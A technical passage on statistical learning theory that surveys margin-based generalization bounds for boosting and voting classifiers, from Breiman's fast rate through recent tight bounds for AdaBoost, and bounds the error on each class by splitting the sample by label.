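$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + 2e^{-N\rho^2/8} + \sqrt{\frac{N\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

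A larger committee approximates the vote more closely, but there are more committees of that size. Taking N = (4/ρ²) ln n makes the exponential term 2/√n, and the square-root term is then about √(2q ln n). In the running example the best N is about 340, and the total excess is 0.39. The standard bound of 2002 gives 0.26 because the contraction lemma avoids counting committees, which removes the factor √(ln n).

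### The faster rate when every margin is large

In 1999 Leo Breiman proved that the error is at most of order q ln n if every training margin exceeds ρ. The faster rate comes from the fact that a fixed classifier with true error p gets n independent examples all right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). By the union bound over M classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that makes no training mistakes has a true error of at most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, with no square root.

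The random average carries this over to votes. Suppose f has a margin above ρ on every training example, and take N = (8/ρ²) ln(2n), rounded up. Then g falls to a margin of ρ/2 or less on any given training example with probability at most 1/(2n), so with probability at least one half it stays above ρ/2 on all n of them. On a fresh example that f gets wrong, g has a margin above ρ/2 with probability at most 1/(2n), or at most 1/n if we look only at the draws that stay above ρ/2 on the whole sample. So at least one average g has no training margin of ρ/2 or less and has a true margin loss at ρ/2 of at least (1 − 1/n)L(f). Applying the union bound to the |H|^N averages,

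$$L(f) \le \frac{N\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

In the running example this is 0.61, which is worse than the standard bound. Both bounds are 0.09 at about 80,000 examples, and with more examples the one with the faster rate is smaller. Breiman's theorem has larger constants. The form given in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (Gao and Zhou, 2010) comes to 3.3 in the running example and is smaller than the standard bound only above about seven million examples.

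The faster rate depends on the smallest margin in the sample, so a single mislabelled example can ruin it. Gao and Zhou removed this weakness. A training error with true value p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is small when p is small, but Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of this. Bernstein's inequality does, and Gao and Zhou used a version of it that estimates the variance from the sample. Leaving out the terms in δ, their result has the form

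$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + c\Big(\sqrt{\hat L_\rho(f)\; q\ln n} + q\ln n\Big)$$

for a constant c, and it holds for all votes and all margins at once. With a margin loss of zero it reduces to Breiman's rate, and with a margin loss of, say, one fifth it has the same order as the 1998 bound. It has become known as the k-th margin bound, because one can take ρ to be the k-th smallest margin in the sample.

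Gao and Zhou's theorem has explicit constants. In the running example, its bound exceeds 1. With a million examples and the same H and margin, it adds 0.022 + 0.167 √L̂_ρ(f) to the training margin loss L̂_ρ(f), while the standard bound for a margin fixed in advance adds 0.026. Gao and Zhou's bound is then smaller only if fewer than about 0.06% of the training examples have margins below 0.3.

### How bad a vote can be

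A bound may be loose because of its proof, or some votes may really have errors as large as the bound allows. An example with a finite set of points shows that the logarithm in the fast rate is necessary. Suppose there are 2,950 equally likely points, all with the label +1, and the training sample is 10,000 draws from them. About 100 of the points will be missing from the sample. A vote that outputs −1 on exactly those points makes no training mistakes, yet its true error is 100/2,950, or 3.4%. If the sample had included every point, any vote with no training mistakes would have had a true error of zero.

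The margin limits how many points a vote can single out. For suitable H and almost any set of about ln|H|/ρ² points, some vote is negative on that set and has a score of at least ρ in absolute value everywhere. With k = ln|H|/ρ² unseen points, the example has an error of order (k/n) ln(n/k), or q ln(1/q) since k/n = q.

*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) gave the first lower bound for votes in terms of margins. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) strengthened the part of that bound that matters when some training margins are small. Its data are again equally likely points labeled +1, but now every point may appear in the sample. The bad vote is negative on the points that appeared least often. For instance, with 100 points and 10,000 draws, each point appears about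 100 times, but the five rarest appear only about 80 times each. A vote that is wrong on those five has a true error of 5% and a training error of about 4%.

In its most general form the theorem reads as follows. For every small enough ρ and τ, and every n in a wide range, there are a data distribution and a finite H such that, with at least a constant probability over the sample, some vote f in conv(H) has a margin loss of at most τ and

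$$L(f) \ge \tau + c\Big(\sqrt{\tau\, q \ln(e/\tau)} + q\ln(1/q)\Big).$$

The original statement has ln n in place of ln(1/q) and covers a narrower range of n. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) found in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* that the original proof gives the version above.

The theorem proves that a bad vote exists, which rules out a better bound for all votes that depends only on |H|, ρ, n and the margin loss. It does not imply that votes on real data are this bad, or that AdaBoost would find the bad vote. It also concerns only the order of the bound, not its numerical value. The 2020 proof requires a margin below 1/40, and its bad vote has a true error of τ/e²⁸, less than one in a trillion. The theorem therefore does not determine how much of the 0.26 in the running example a vote could lose.

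A bound that uses more information about the vote can be lower. The weak hypotheses in the construction output only −1 and +1, but many trees in gradient boosting output values close to zero on most examples. Grønlund and colleagues prove a bound that replaces 1/ρ² with a quantity that also depends on how far the weak hypotheses' outputs are from their weighted average. Suppose ten weak hypotheses each have weight 0.1, and on every training example one outputs the correct label and the other nine output 0. Every margin is then 0.1, so 1/ρ² is 100, but the new quantity is about 10.

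Koltchinskii and colleagues instead use the weights, in a bound that balances the margins against the number of weak hypotheses with substantial weight. The bound therefore favours a vote in which a few members have most of the weight. They concede that the constants are far from optimal and too large.

### Closing the gap for a finite H

Grønlund and colleagues conjectured that their lower bound had the right form and that the upper bounds could come down to meet it. Larsen and Schalburg proved this in November 2025 for weak hypotheses with outputs −1 and +1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every vote and every margin above √(e ln|H|/n),

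$$L(f) \le \hat L_\rho(f) + c\Big(\sqrt{\hat L_\rho(f)\Big(q\ln\frac{e}{\hat L_\rho(f)} + \frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\Big)} + q\ln\frac1q + \frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\Big).$$

The proof starts from the random average g and treats its errors more carefully than Schapire and colleagues did in 1998. They bounded the probability that f is wrong on a fresh example while g has a margin above ρ/2. An exact calculation subtracts from this probability the fraction of training examples on which g has a margin above ρ/2 while f has a margin of at most ρ. Larsen and Schalburg keep this negative term, which the 1998 proof drops.

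The proof compares the two terms using the fact that the chance of g having a margin above ρ/2 on an example depends only on the margin u of f there. Let φ(u) equal this chance when u is at most 0, and fall linearly from its value at 0 to zero at u = ρ. The expected value of φ on fresh data is at least the first term, and its average on the sample is at most the second. The first term minus the second is therefore at most the expected value of φ minus its training average, where φ is a single function of the margin.

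The standard Rademacher complexity proof applies here with φ in place of the ramp loss. It uses symmetrisation, contraction, the equality of the complexities of conv(H) and H, and Massart's lemma. The slope of φ is at most (c/ρ) exp(−Nρ²/c), which is very small when N is large. Replacing f by g then adds an error of about exp(−Nρ²/c) · √q, where the 1998 proof has exp(−Nρ²/8), so a smaller committee is enough. With a margin loss of one fifth, N can be of order 1/ρ², while the older proof needs a further factor of ln n.

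The table gives the order of the excess over the margin loss, without constants and without the terms in δ.

| Result | Every margin above ρ | Margin loss L̂ above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | √(q ln n) | √(q ln n) |
| Breiman, 1999 | q ln n | no bound |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002 | √q | √q |
| Gao and Zhou | q ln n | √(L̂ q ln n) + q ln n |
| Larsen and Schalburg | q ln(1/q) | √(L̂ q ln(e/L̂)) + q ln(1/q) |
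| Lower bound, Grønlund and colleagues | q ln(1/q) | √(L̂ q ln(e/L̂)) + q ln(1/q) |

When L̂ is a constant such as one fifth, the standard bound already has the best order. It is weak when the margin loss is small. In the running example with a margin loss of 0.01, √q is 0.088, while the two terms in Larsen and Schalburg's row are 0.021 and 0.037. Their theorem gives no value for c, so these figures are not guarantees. The lower bound does not cover the case where n exceeds 2 to a power of |H|, and the best order there is still unknown.

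### Classes of finite VC dimension

For an infinite H, the VC dimension d replaces ln|H|, so q = d/(ρ²n). Dudley's classical bound limits the Rademacher complexity of such a class on k points to at most √(c′d/k) for a constant c′, so the complexity term of the standard bound is again a constant times √q. But the fast rate had two logarithms in this setting, as Gao and Zhou's version is of order q ln(n/d) ln n.

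*Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, February 2025) reduced the two logarithms to Γ(1/q), where Γ(x) = ln(x) · ln²(ln x). With 10,000 examples, a margin of 0.3 and d = 9, 1/q is 100 and Γ(100) is 10.7, while ln(100) alone is 4.6.

The proof uses a second sample of n examples and replaces the infinitely many votes with a finite set that approximates every vote to within ρ/2 on all 2n points. Only scores between −ρ and ρ affect the comparison, so the proof first cuts scores off at those values, which makes a smaller set sufficient. The size of this set depends on how many points the votes can shatter with a gap β. This means that each point has a fixed level and, for every combination of "above" and "below" across the points, some vote lies at least β on the chosen side of the level at each point.

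Rademacher complexity limits that number. If the votes shatter k points with gap β, then for every pattern of random signs, some vote minus the levels has an average product with the signs of at least β. The levels' contribution averages to zero over the signs, so the complexity of conv(H) on those points is at least β. This complexity equals that of H, which is at most √(c′d/k), so k is at most c′d/β². The proof thus uses Rademacher complexity to limit the number of votes, and a union bound over them completes it.

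### The exact order for AdaBoost

Suppose the weak learner always finds a hypothesis with an edge of at least γ. After ln(n)/γ² rounds, AdaBoost's vote has a margin above γ/2 on every training example. With an edge of 0.2 and 10,000 examples, this takes 231 rounds. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proved in July 2026 that the error is then at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\gamma^2 n}\,\ln\frac{\gamma^2 n}{d} + \frac1n\,\ln\frac1\delta.$$

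This removes the factor ln²(ln x) from the earlier result. The proof is short, and the new part is a bound for any vote whose training margins all exceed some ρ. Write K = cd/ρ² for a constant c, and let

$$\varepsilon = \frac{10}{n}\Big(K\ln\frac{6n}{K} + \ln\frac{e}{\delta}\Big),$$

with the first logarithm counted as at least 1. The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no vote has all its training margins above ρ and a true error of ε or more. If ε is 1 or more there is nothing to prove.

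The classical proof draws a second, "ghost" sample of n examples and looks for a vote that makes many mistakes on it. Høgsgaard draws only m = εn/2 ghost examples, rounded down, and looks for a vote that gets all of them wrong. If a bad vote exists for the training sample, it gets all m ghost examples wrong with probability at least ε^m. So the probability that a bad vote exists is at most ε^(−m) times the probability that some vote has a margin above ρ on all n training examples and a margin of at most 0 on all m ghost examples.

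The two samples together form a pool of n + m examples. All the examples come from the same distribution, so every choice of m of them is equally likely to be the ghost sample. A set of m examples is achievable if some vote has margins of at most 0 on that set and above ρ on the rest of the pool. The probability of the event is the average, over pools, of the fraction of sets of size m that are achievable. It remains to show that few of these sets are achievable.

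**The gap limits the count.** Suppose the achievable sets shatter k points of the pool, so that they pick out every subset of those points. Then for every pattern of signs σ there is a vote f with a margin above ρ where σ_i = +1 and at most 0 where σ_i = −1. At each of the k points,

$$\sigma_i\Big(y_i f(x_i) - \frac{\rho}{2}\Big) \ge \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

Average this over the points and then over the random signs. The term with ρ/2 on the left averages to zero, and the rest is at most the complexity of the margins, which equals that of H. This leaves

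$$\frac{\rho}{2} \le \hat R_k(H) \le \sqrt{\frac{c'd}{k}},$$

so k is at most 4c′d/ρ², which is no more than K if c is at least 4c′. The small ghost sample is essential to this step. Because the vote must get every ghost example wrong, no point in the pool has a margin between 0 and ρ. A ghost sample of n examples would contain some that the vote gets right with a small margin, and the gap would be gone.

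**Counting.** By Sauer's lemma, which bounds the number of sets in a family through its VC dimension, at most (e(n + m)/K)^K sets are achievable. The number of all sets of size m is at least ((n + m)/m)^m. Dividing one by the other and multiplying by ε^(−m), we find that a bad vote exists with probability at most

$$\Big(\frac{e(n+m)}{K}\Big)^{K}\, 2^{-m},$$

since m is at most ε(n + m)/2. The choice of ε makes m large enough for the factor 2^(−m) to bring this below δ. Taking ρ = γ/2 gives the theorem for AdaBoost.

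The paper states that the proof idea arose in interactions with ChatGPT 5.5 and acknowledges a significant contribution from the model.

Høgsgaard and co-authors had already proved the matching lower bound in 2023. It applies to the vote that AdaBoost itself returns, unlike the 2020 bound. For suitable d, γ and n, there are a data distribution and a weak learner with which AdaBoost's error has the order above. AdaBoost may do better with a more favorable weak learner on other data.

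The constants are still large. A class that shatters d points has complexity 1 on those points, so c′ is at least 1 and c is at least 4. With d = 9 and an edge of 0.2, the formula for ε then stays above 1 until n reaches about 210,000.

### Removing the logarithm

AdaBoost is not the best way to use a weak learner. Larsen and Ritzert proved in 2022 that the best possible error for any algorithm given only a weak learner with edge γ is of order d/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n. No theorem about all large-margin votes can give this rate. As da Cunha, Larsen and Ritzert point out in *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes* (2024), existing lower bounds already show that some of these votes have the extra logarithm in their error. The algorithms that reach the rate train several boosted votes on different parts of the data and take a majority of their predictions. This majority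 is a vote among signs of votes, which in general is not the sign of any member of conv(H).

Three votes are enough if only the expected error matters. Høgsgaard and Larsen split the training data into three equal parts, run AdaBoost on each, and take a majority vote of the three results. Let p_x be the probability, over the draw of a training set, that one boosted vote is wrong at x. The majority is wrong at x only if at least two of the three votes are, which has probability at most 3p_x².

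We group the points x by the size of p_x, with p_x between 2^(−i−1) and 2^(−i) in group i. Each boosted vote has large margins on the training examples in a group, so the margin bound applies to each group by itself. A group with a high error must therefore contain few training examples and so have a small probability, at most about i · 2^i · d/(γ²n), apart from a factor that grows very slowly with i. Multiplying by p_x², which is about 4^(−i), gives contributions that shrink like i · 2^(−i) and sum to order d/(γ²n). With a single vote, the multiplier would be 2^(−i), and the contributions would not shrink.

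This result bounds the average error over training sets, so it gives no failure probability δ. A majority vote over boosted classifiers, each trained on a random resample of the data, reaches the optimal order of error with probability at least 1 − δ and needs on the order of ln(n/δ) resamples.

*Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, October 2026) sharpens the guarantee for this resampling method by replacing d/γ² with the γ-VC dimension of H. This is the largest number k of points for which H contains a weak hypothesis with an edge of at least γ, whatever the points' labels and weights (the paper's γ is twice the edge). Rademacher complexity again gives the general upper bound on k. With equal weights and random signs for labels, an edge of γ means a score of 2γ against the signs. The complexity on the k points is therefore at least 2γ, so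 k is at most c′d/(4γ²).

For some classes this limit is far too high. For decision stumps on s features, the γ-VC dimension is of order √s/γ, up to logarithms, as long as s is below about 1/γ². With s fixed, halving the edge therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed, whereas the general bound grows fourfold.

### Infinite classes with some small margins

For classes of finite VC dimension, the exact order of the bound is open when some training margins are small, which is usual with noisy data. Høgsgaard's proof needs every training margin to exceed ρ. When some do not, the best upper bound is Høgsgaard and Larsen's, which has a square-root term of order √(L̂ q Γ(1/q)). The corresponding term in the lower bound is √(L̂ q ln(e/L̂)). Larsen and Schalburg report that they could not extend their proof to this setting. With 1/q = 100 and a margin loss of 0.05, the two terms differ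 by a factor of about 1.6, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the constants.

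## Splitting the sample by label to bound each class's error

The bounds so far limit the overall error L. To bound L₊, we can set the negative training examples to one side, apply the standard bound to the positives alone, and then do the same with the negatives to bound L₋. Let L̂₊,ρ(f) be the margin loss on the positives, meaning the fraction of the n₊ positive training examples whose margin is at most ρ, and define L̂₋,ρ(f) in the same way. Fix a margin for each class, ρ₊ and ρ₋, and a failure probability δ before looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted vote f in conv(H) satisfies both

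$$L_+(f) \le \hat L_{+,\rho_+}(f) + \frac{2}{\rho_+}R^+_{n_+}(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_+}},$$

$$L_-(f) \le \hat L_{-,\rho_-}(f) + \frac{2}{\rho_-}R^-_{n_-}(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_-}}.$$

R⁺ is the Rademacher complexity of H on points drawn from the distribution of the positives, and R⁻ is the same quantity for the negatives.

### Why the standard bound applies to one class

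We can draw each example by first drawing its label, which is +1 with probability p, and then drawing x from the distribution P₊ of the positives or P₋ of the negatives, depending on the label. Drawing all n labels before any of the x's gives the same distribution over samples. Given the labels, the positive examples are n₊ independent draws from P₊. The standard bound holds for any distribution, including one that produces only positive labels, and under that distribution the overall error is L₊. Applying the bound to the n₊ positive examples with failure probability δ/2 gives the first inequality above, and applying it to the negatives in the same way gives the second. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

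The vote can be trained on all n examples. The negatives then affect which vote AdaBoost returns, and therefore its errors on the positives, but the first inequality still applies because it holds for every vote in conv(H) at once. Splitting by label sets no data aside for testing. Every example helps train the vote and enters the bound for its own class.

The union bound does not require the two samples to be independent of each other, and Rigollet and Tong explicitly do not assume it. Suppose a hospital enrols ill patients from different families and one healthy sibling of each. The patients are independent of one another, and so are the siblings, but each patient resembles their own sibling. Both per-class bounds still hold, although the standard proof does not apply directly to the pooled sample. In this example, L₋ is the false-alarm rate among healthy siblings of patients, which may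 differ from the rate among healthy people in general.

The same argument works for any bounded loss. A lemma in *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) uses it to bound the gap between true and training loss within one class. The bound holds in both directions because the proof also applies the standard theorem to one minus the loss.

### When the number of positives is random

The bound holds equally well when n₊ is random, as it is in a random sample. For each possible pattern of labels, the first inequality fails with probability at most δ/2, so its average failure probability over the patterns is also at most δ/2. We can therefore put the observed count into the formula. If the sample has no positives, we use the trivial bound of 1. Rigollet and Tong reach the same conclusion by symmetry. Because the examples are exchangeable, the positions of the negatives don't matter, and we may assume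 that they come first.

Before collecting the data, however, we have to predict n₊, which is binomial with mean np. Rigollet and Tong use Hoeffding's inequality to show that n₊ falls below np/2 with probability at most exp(−np²/2). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, needed the same step to compare error rates between groups of people, and used a Chernoff bound to get exp(−np/8). The difference is large for a rare class. With 10,000 examples and p = 0.01, the Hoeffding bound is 0.61 and the Chernoff bound is 0.000004. The Hoeffding bound is small only when n is well above 1/p², while the Chernoff bound only requires n to be well above 1/p.

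Some studies fix the number of examples in each class by design. A case-control study might recruit 1,000 ill people and 1,000 healthy ones, although only one person in a hundred is ill in the population. The pooled sample is not a random sample from the population, so the standard bound does not apply to the population error L. The per-class bounds still hold, and if we know p we can combine them into a bound on L through L = pL₊ + (1 − p)L₋.

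### The running example

The running example has 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, a margin of 0.3 for both classes, and δ = 0.05. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity in each class.

| | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Complexity of H, at most | 0.118 | 0.039 |
| Complexity term | 0.784 | 0.261 |
| Confidence term | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| **Total above the class's margin loss** | **0.83** | **0.28** |
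| Overall bound divided by the class's share | 2.60 | 0.29 |

Even if every positive training example had a margin above 0.3, the theorem would guarantee only that the vote correctly classifies at least 17% of the positives. Even then, lowering the bound on the positives' error to 0.26 would require 10,000 positives, or about 100,000 examples in all. The guarantee for the negatives is nearly as good as the overall one, because they make up most of the sample.

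Constants matter at this scale. Rigollet and Tong's one-class lemma for weighted votes holds in both directions for any loss with a bounded slope. With the ramp loss, it gives a bound of 2.0 for the positives instead of 0.83, mainly because its contraction step has the extra factor of 2.

The complexity measured on the positives may be much lower than the bound from Massart's lemma. Suppose the positives are so alike that each weak hypothesis outputs −1 on all of them or +1 on all of them. On the positives, H then has the complexity of a single pair h and −h, about 0.8/√n₊ or 0.025, and the complexity term falls from 0.78 to 0.17. The bound with the measured complexity has a larger confidence term, 0.14 here, but the two terms would add up to only 0.31.

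### Comparison with dividing the overall bound

A simpler way to bound L₊ is to divide the overall bound by p, since L₊ ≤ L/p. In the running example, this turns an excess of 0.26 into 2.6 (last row of the table). It also multiplies the margin loss on the negatives by 1/p, although L₊ is the error on positives only.

Most of the damage comes from using the complexity of H on all n examples. Suppose instead that we bound the joint probability pL₊ directly, with a loss equal to the ramp loss on positives and zero on negatives. Then only the positives contribute to the sum inside the Rademacher complexity. The complexity of H restricted to the positives, on the full sample, is

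$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\sigma_i h(x_i) = \frac{n_+}{n}\,\hat R_{n_+}(H),$$

where R̂ on the right is the empirical complexity on the n₊ positives. In the running example this is at most 0.1 × 0.118 = 0.012. Dividing by p = 0.1 brings back 0.118, the same figure that splitting gives. So splitting loses nothing in the complexity term, while the cruder calculation divides 0.037 by 0.1 and gets 0.37.

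The restricted complexity is never larger than R̂_n(H). For each h, the terms from the negatives average to zero over their random signs, and averaging before taking the supremum cannot give a larger value than averaging after. R̂ on the positives is therefore at most n/n₊ times R̂_n(H), so splitting never gives a larger complexity term than division. If the complexity on n points is about B/√n with the same B for both classes, as in Massart's lemma, the term from division is larger by a factor of 1/√p, which is 3.2 here. If all the weak hypotheses agree with one another on every negative, the two terms are equal.

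The direct bound on pL₊ still has a larger confidence term, because McDiarmid's inequality allows for a change of 1/n in the average loss from each of the 10,000 examples, including the negatives, most of which have no effect on it. After dividing by p, the confidence term is 0.136, compared with 0.043 from splitting, and the total bound is 0.92 instead of 0.83. Dividing also requires the true share p, which is usually unknown, while the split bound uses only the count n₊.

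Splitting gives a worse bound on the overall error, though. Averaging the two class bounds with weights 0.1 and 0.9 shows that L is at most the margin loss plus 0.33, while the standard bound gives the margin loss plus 0.26.

### A separate margin for each class

The two inequalities come from separate applications of the theorem, so ρ₊ and ρ₋ can differ. For the positives in the running example, the total is 0.235/ρ₊ + 0.043, which exceeds 1 for margins below about 0.25 and is 0.51 at a margin of 0.5. The negatives' bound is vacuous only below a margin of about 0.08. The two complexity terms are equal when the positives' margin is √(n₋/n₊) = 3 times the negatives'.

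We can also choose each margin after training, from the same list of ten as before. Both inequalities must then hold at all ten margins, so we need 20 statements, each with a failure probability of 0.0025. This raises the confidence term from 0.043 to 0.055 for the positives and from 0.014 to 0.018 for the negatives.

Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, use separate margins too, but to bound the overall error. They divide each positive's term in the Rademacher sum by ρ₊ and each negative's by ρ₋, and keep the whole sample together. The proof of the contraction lemma treats one example at a time, so it allows a different slope for each. For a finite H, the argument behind Massart's lemma bounds this complexity by

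$$\frac1n\sqrt{2\ln|H|\Big(\frac{n_+}{\rho_+^2}+\frac{n_-}{\rho_-^2}\Big)}.$$

Cortes and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for linear classifiers. In the running example, halving ρ₊ from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the complexity term in the overall bound only from 0.248 to 0.283. The same change doubles the term in the bound for the positive class, from 0.78 to 1.57, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing about an error rate. A small margin on a rare class therefore hardly affects the guarantee about L, even when it removes any guarantee about L₊.

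### More than two classes

With K classes, we apply the bound to each class with failure probability δ/K, so by a union bound all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) do this for neural networks in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. They define the margin of an example as the score of its true class minus the largest score of any other class. Their bound for class j depends on that class's margin γ_j and number of examples n_j. Averaging the K bounds gives a bound on the error for a test set with equally many examples from each class. Their theorem has 4/γ_j where the formula above has 2/ρ, because it allows any margins to be chosen after training.

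The union bound itself costs little. With 1,000 examples in a class and δ = 0.05, going from 2 classes to 100 raises the confidence term from 0.043 to 0.062. The complexity can grow much faster. In a K-class vote each weak hypothesis names a class, and the score of a class is the total weight of the hypotheses that name it. The margin then involves a maximum over K − 1 rival classes. The complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of the complexities of the functions inside it, and for each rival the difference between the two scores is a weighted average of functions with values −1, 0 and 1. This gives, for class j,

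$$\text{complexity term} \le (K-1)\,\frac{2}{\rho_j}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|H|}{n_j}}.$$

For K = 2, this equals the earlier figure. With three classes, 1,000 weak hypotheses, a margin of 0.3 and 10,000 examples in the class, it is 0.50.

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) gives a related bound for linear classifiers on a full sample with classes of equal size. Each class adds an amount to the complexity that depends on the average size and spread of its feature vectors, divided by the square of the class's margin. Like the bound from Cortes and colleagues, this bound combines the classes into one number.

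### The fast rate within each class

The bound that Høgsgaard proved in July 2026 holds for every distribution of labelled examples, so it also holds for the positives alone. If a vote has a margin above ρ on every positive training example, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error L₊ is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\rho^2 n_+}\,\ln\frac{\rho^2 n_+}{d} + \frac{1}{n_+}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

where d is the VC dimension of H. The margins on the negatives do not matter for this bound. One mislabelled negative with a margin below ρ therefore rules out the fast rate for L₋ and for the overall error L, but not for L₊.

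If the weak learner has an edge of at least γ on every reweighting of the full sample, AdaBoost meets the condition for both classes, with ρ = γ/2, after enough rounds. The weak learner does not have to beat chance on each class separately. With 10% positives, the rule "always negative" has an edge of 0.4 in the first round but misclassifies every positive. AdaBoost then raises the weight on the positives to one half, where that rule has no edge, so the weak learner has to find a better one.

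The constants are a bigger problem for a rare class. For d = 9 and an edge of 0.2, Høgsgaard's formula drops below 1 at 210,000 examples. These must all come from the rare class, so if one example in ten is positive, the sample needs about 2.1 million examples in total. For a finite H, the explicit bound from the union over committees becomes tighter than the standard bound at about 80,000 positives, or 800,000 examples, if all the positives' margins exceed 0.3.

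Dividing the overall bound by p loses a factor of 1/√p compared with splitting when the bound shrinks like 1/√n, but it loses much less at the fast rate. There the overall bound shrinks roughly like 1/n, and dividing by p gives 1/(np), or about 1/n₊, so only the logarithm is larger than with splitting. With 800,000 examples and all margins above 0.3, the explicit bound on L is 0.011. Dividing it by p = 0.1 gives 0.11, compared with 0.09 from splitting.

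When some margins in a class are small, we can apply Larsen and Schalburg's theorem for finite H to that class, with its own margin loss. For the positives, q₊ = ln|H|/(ρ²n₊) replaces q. In the running example q₊ is 0.077, nine times the value for the negatives, and the smallest margin the theorem allows for the positives is 0.14.

### Conditional moments

Splitting works for any group of examples that we can pick out without looking at the classifier. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, prove a general version of this for conditional moments. A conditional moment is the average of some quantity between 0 and 1 over the examples for which a given event holds. If the event is "the label is positive" and the quantity is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the moment is L₊. With the same quantity, the event "the label is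 positive and the person is a woman", for example, gives the error rate on positives among women.

Their proof follows that of Woodworth and colleagues. It fixes the set of examples for which the event holds, and treats those examples as independent draws from the conditional distribution. With n_j such examples, the gap between the true and the training value of the moment is at most

$$2R_{n_j}(H) + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n_j}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_j}}$$

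with probability at least 1 − δ. The middle term, 0.063 for the positives in the running example, arises because they define complexity with an absolute value. A second version replaces the observed count with half the expected count, np_j/2, where p_j is the probability of the event. It requires np_j to be at least 8 ln(2/δ), or about 30 for δ = 0.05.

The formula has no factor 1/ρ because the lemma concerns the randomised classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues use, not majority votes. A randomised classifier draws one member of H at random, according to the weights, for each prediction. Its error on the positives is the weighted average of its members' errors, so a bound that holds for every member of H also holds for the randomised classifier. A vote can have a much lower error than this average. For example, if three equally weighted hypotheses each get a different third of the positives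 wrong, the randomised classifier has an error of 1/3 on the positives, while the vote makes no mistakes on them.

Wherever the vote is wrong, at least half the weight is on wrong hypotheses, so L₊ for the vote is at most twice L₊ for the randomised classifier. With the constants used here, the randomised classifier's error on positives in the running example exceeds its training value by at most 0.118 + 0.043 = 0.16. If the weak hypotheses misclassify 10% of the training positives on average, the vote's error on positives is at most 2 × (0.10 + 0.16) = 0.52. This is better than 0.83, but an average error of 30% gives 0.92. AdaBoost's weak hypotheses often have errors closer to a half, and then the doubled bound exceeds 1.

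The lemma requires an event that does not depend on the classifier. Precision, the share of predicted positives that are truly positive, conditions on the prediction, so each vote has its own subset of examples. Neither the lemma nor splitting by label therefore applies to precision.

### Changes in the class proportions

L₊ depends only on the distribution of the positives, and L₋ only on that of the negatives. Both per-class bounds therefore remain valid if the share of positives changes after training but the distribution within each class stays the same. Cao and colleagues make this assumption when they train on unbalanced data and measure the error on balanced data.

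The overall error does change with the class proportions. The classifier from the introduction, which misses half of the positives and makes no other mistakes, has an overall error of 5% when a tenth of the examples are positive and 25% when half are. A bound on L for one set of proportions does not apply to another, but the per-class bounds give an overall bound for any share p′ of positives. In the running example, its excess is 0.83p′ + 0.28(1 − p′), which is 0.55 for balanced classes and 0.28 when one example in a hundred is positive.

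The assumption can fail. A hospital's ill patients may have large tumours, while a screening programme finds mostly small ones. The distribution of the positives has changed along with their number, so the bound on L₊ from the hospital's data does not apply to the people being screened.

### Mislabelled examples

Splitting by label relies on the labels in the data, and some of them may be wrong. The two inequalities then bound the error rates among the examples labelled positive and among those labelled negative. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) describes such data as mixtures. Let κ₊ be the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative, and κ₋ the share of examples labelled negative that are really positive. The examples labelled positive then come from P₊ with weight 1 − κ₊ and from P₋ with weight κ₊. When the vote classifies a mislabelled negative correctly, the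 data count this as a mistake. Leaving ties aside, the error rate among examples labelled positive is

$$\tilde L_+ = (1-\kappa_+)L_+ + \kappa_+(1-L_-),$$

and the formula for the negatives is the same with the signs exchanged.

When a class is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make a large share of its labels wrong. Suppose a tenth of the examples are positive and annotators flip each label with probability 5%. Correctly labelled positives make up 9.5% of the data and mislabelled negatives 4.5%, so κ₊ is 0.32, while κ₋ is only 0.006. A perfect vote would therefore appear to misclassify 32% of the examples labelled positive.

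Noise can also reverse the ranking of two votes on one class. Suppose one vote has L₊ = 10% and L₋ = 2%, and another has L₊ = 15% and L₋ = 20%. The second is worse on both classes, but under the noise above its error among examples labelled positive is 36%, compared with 38% for the first, because it predicts "positive" more often. However, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random flips preserve the expected ordering of hypotheses by overall error. For a flip rate η below one half, the noisy error is η + (1 − 2η)L, which rises with L.

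Noise also preserves the ordering of classifiers by balanced error, (L₊ + L₋)/2, even when the two classes have different noise rates. Adding the two formulas shows that noise multiplies the balanced error by 1 − κ₊ − κ₋ and adds (κ₊ + κ₋)/2. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Menon and colleagues showed that no other function of the two class errors has this property for all noise rates and class proportions.

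If we know the noise rates, we can solve the two equations for the true error:

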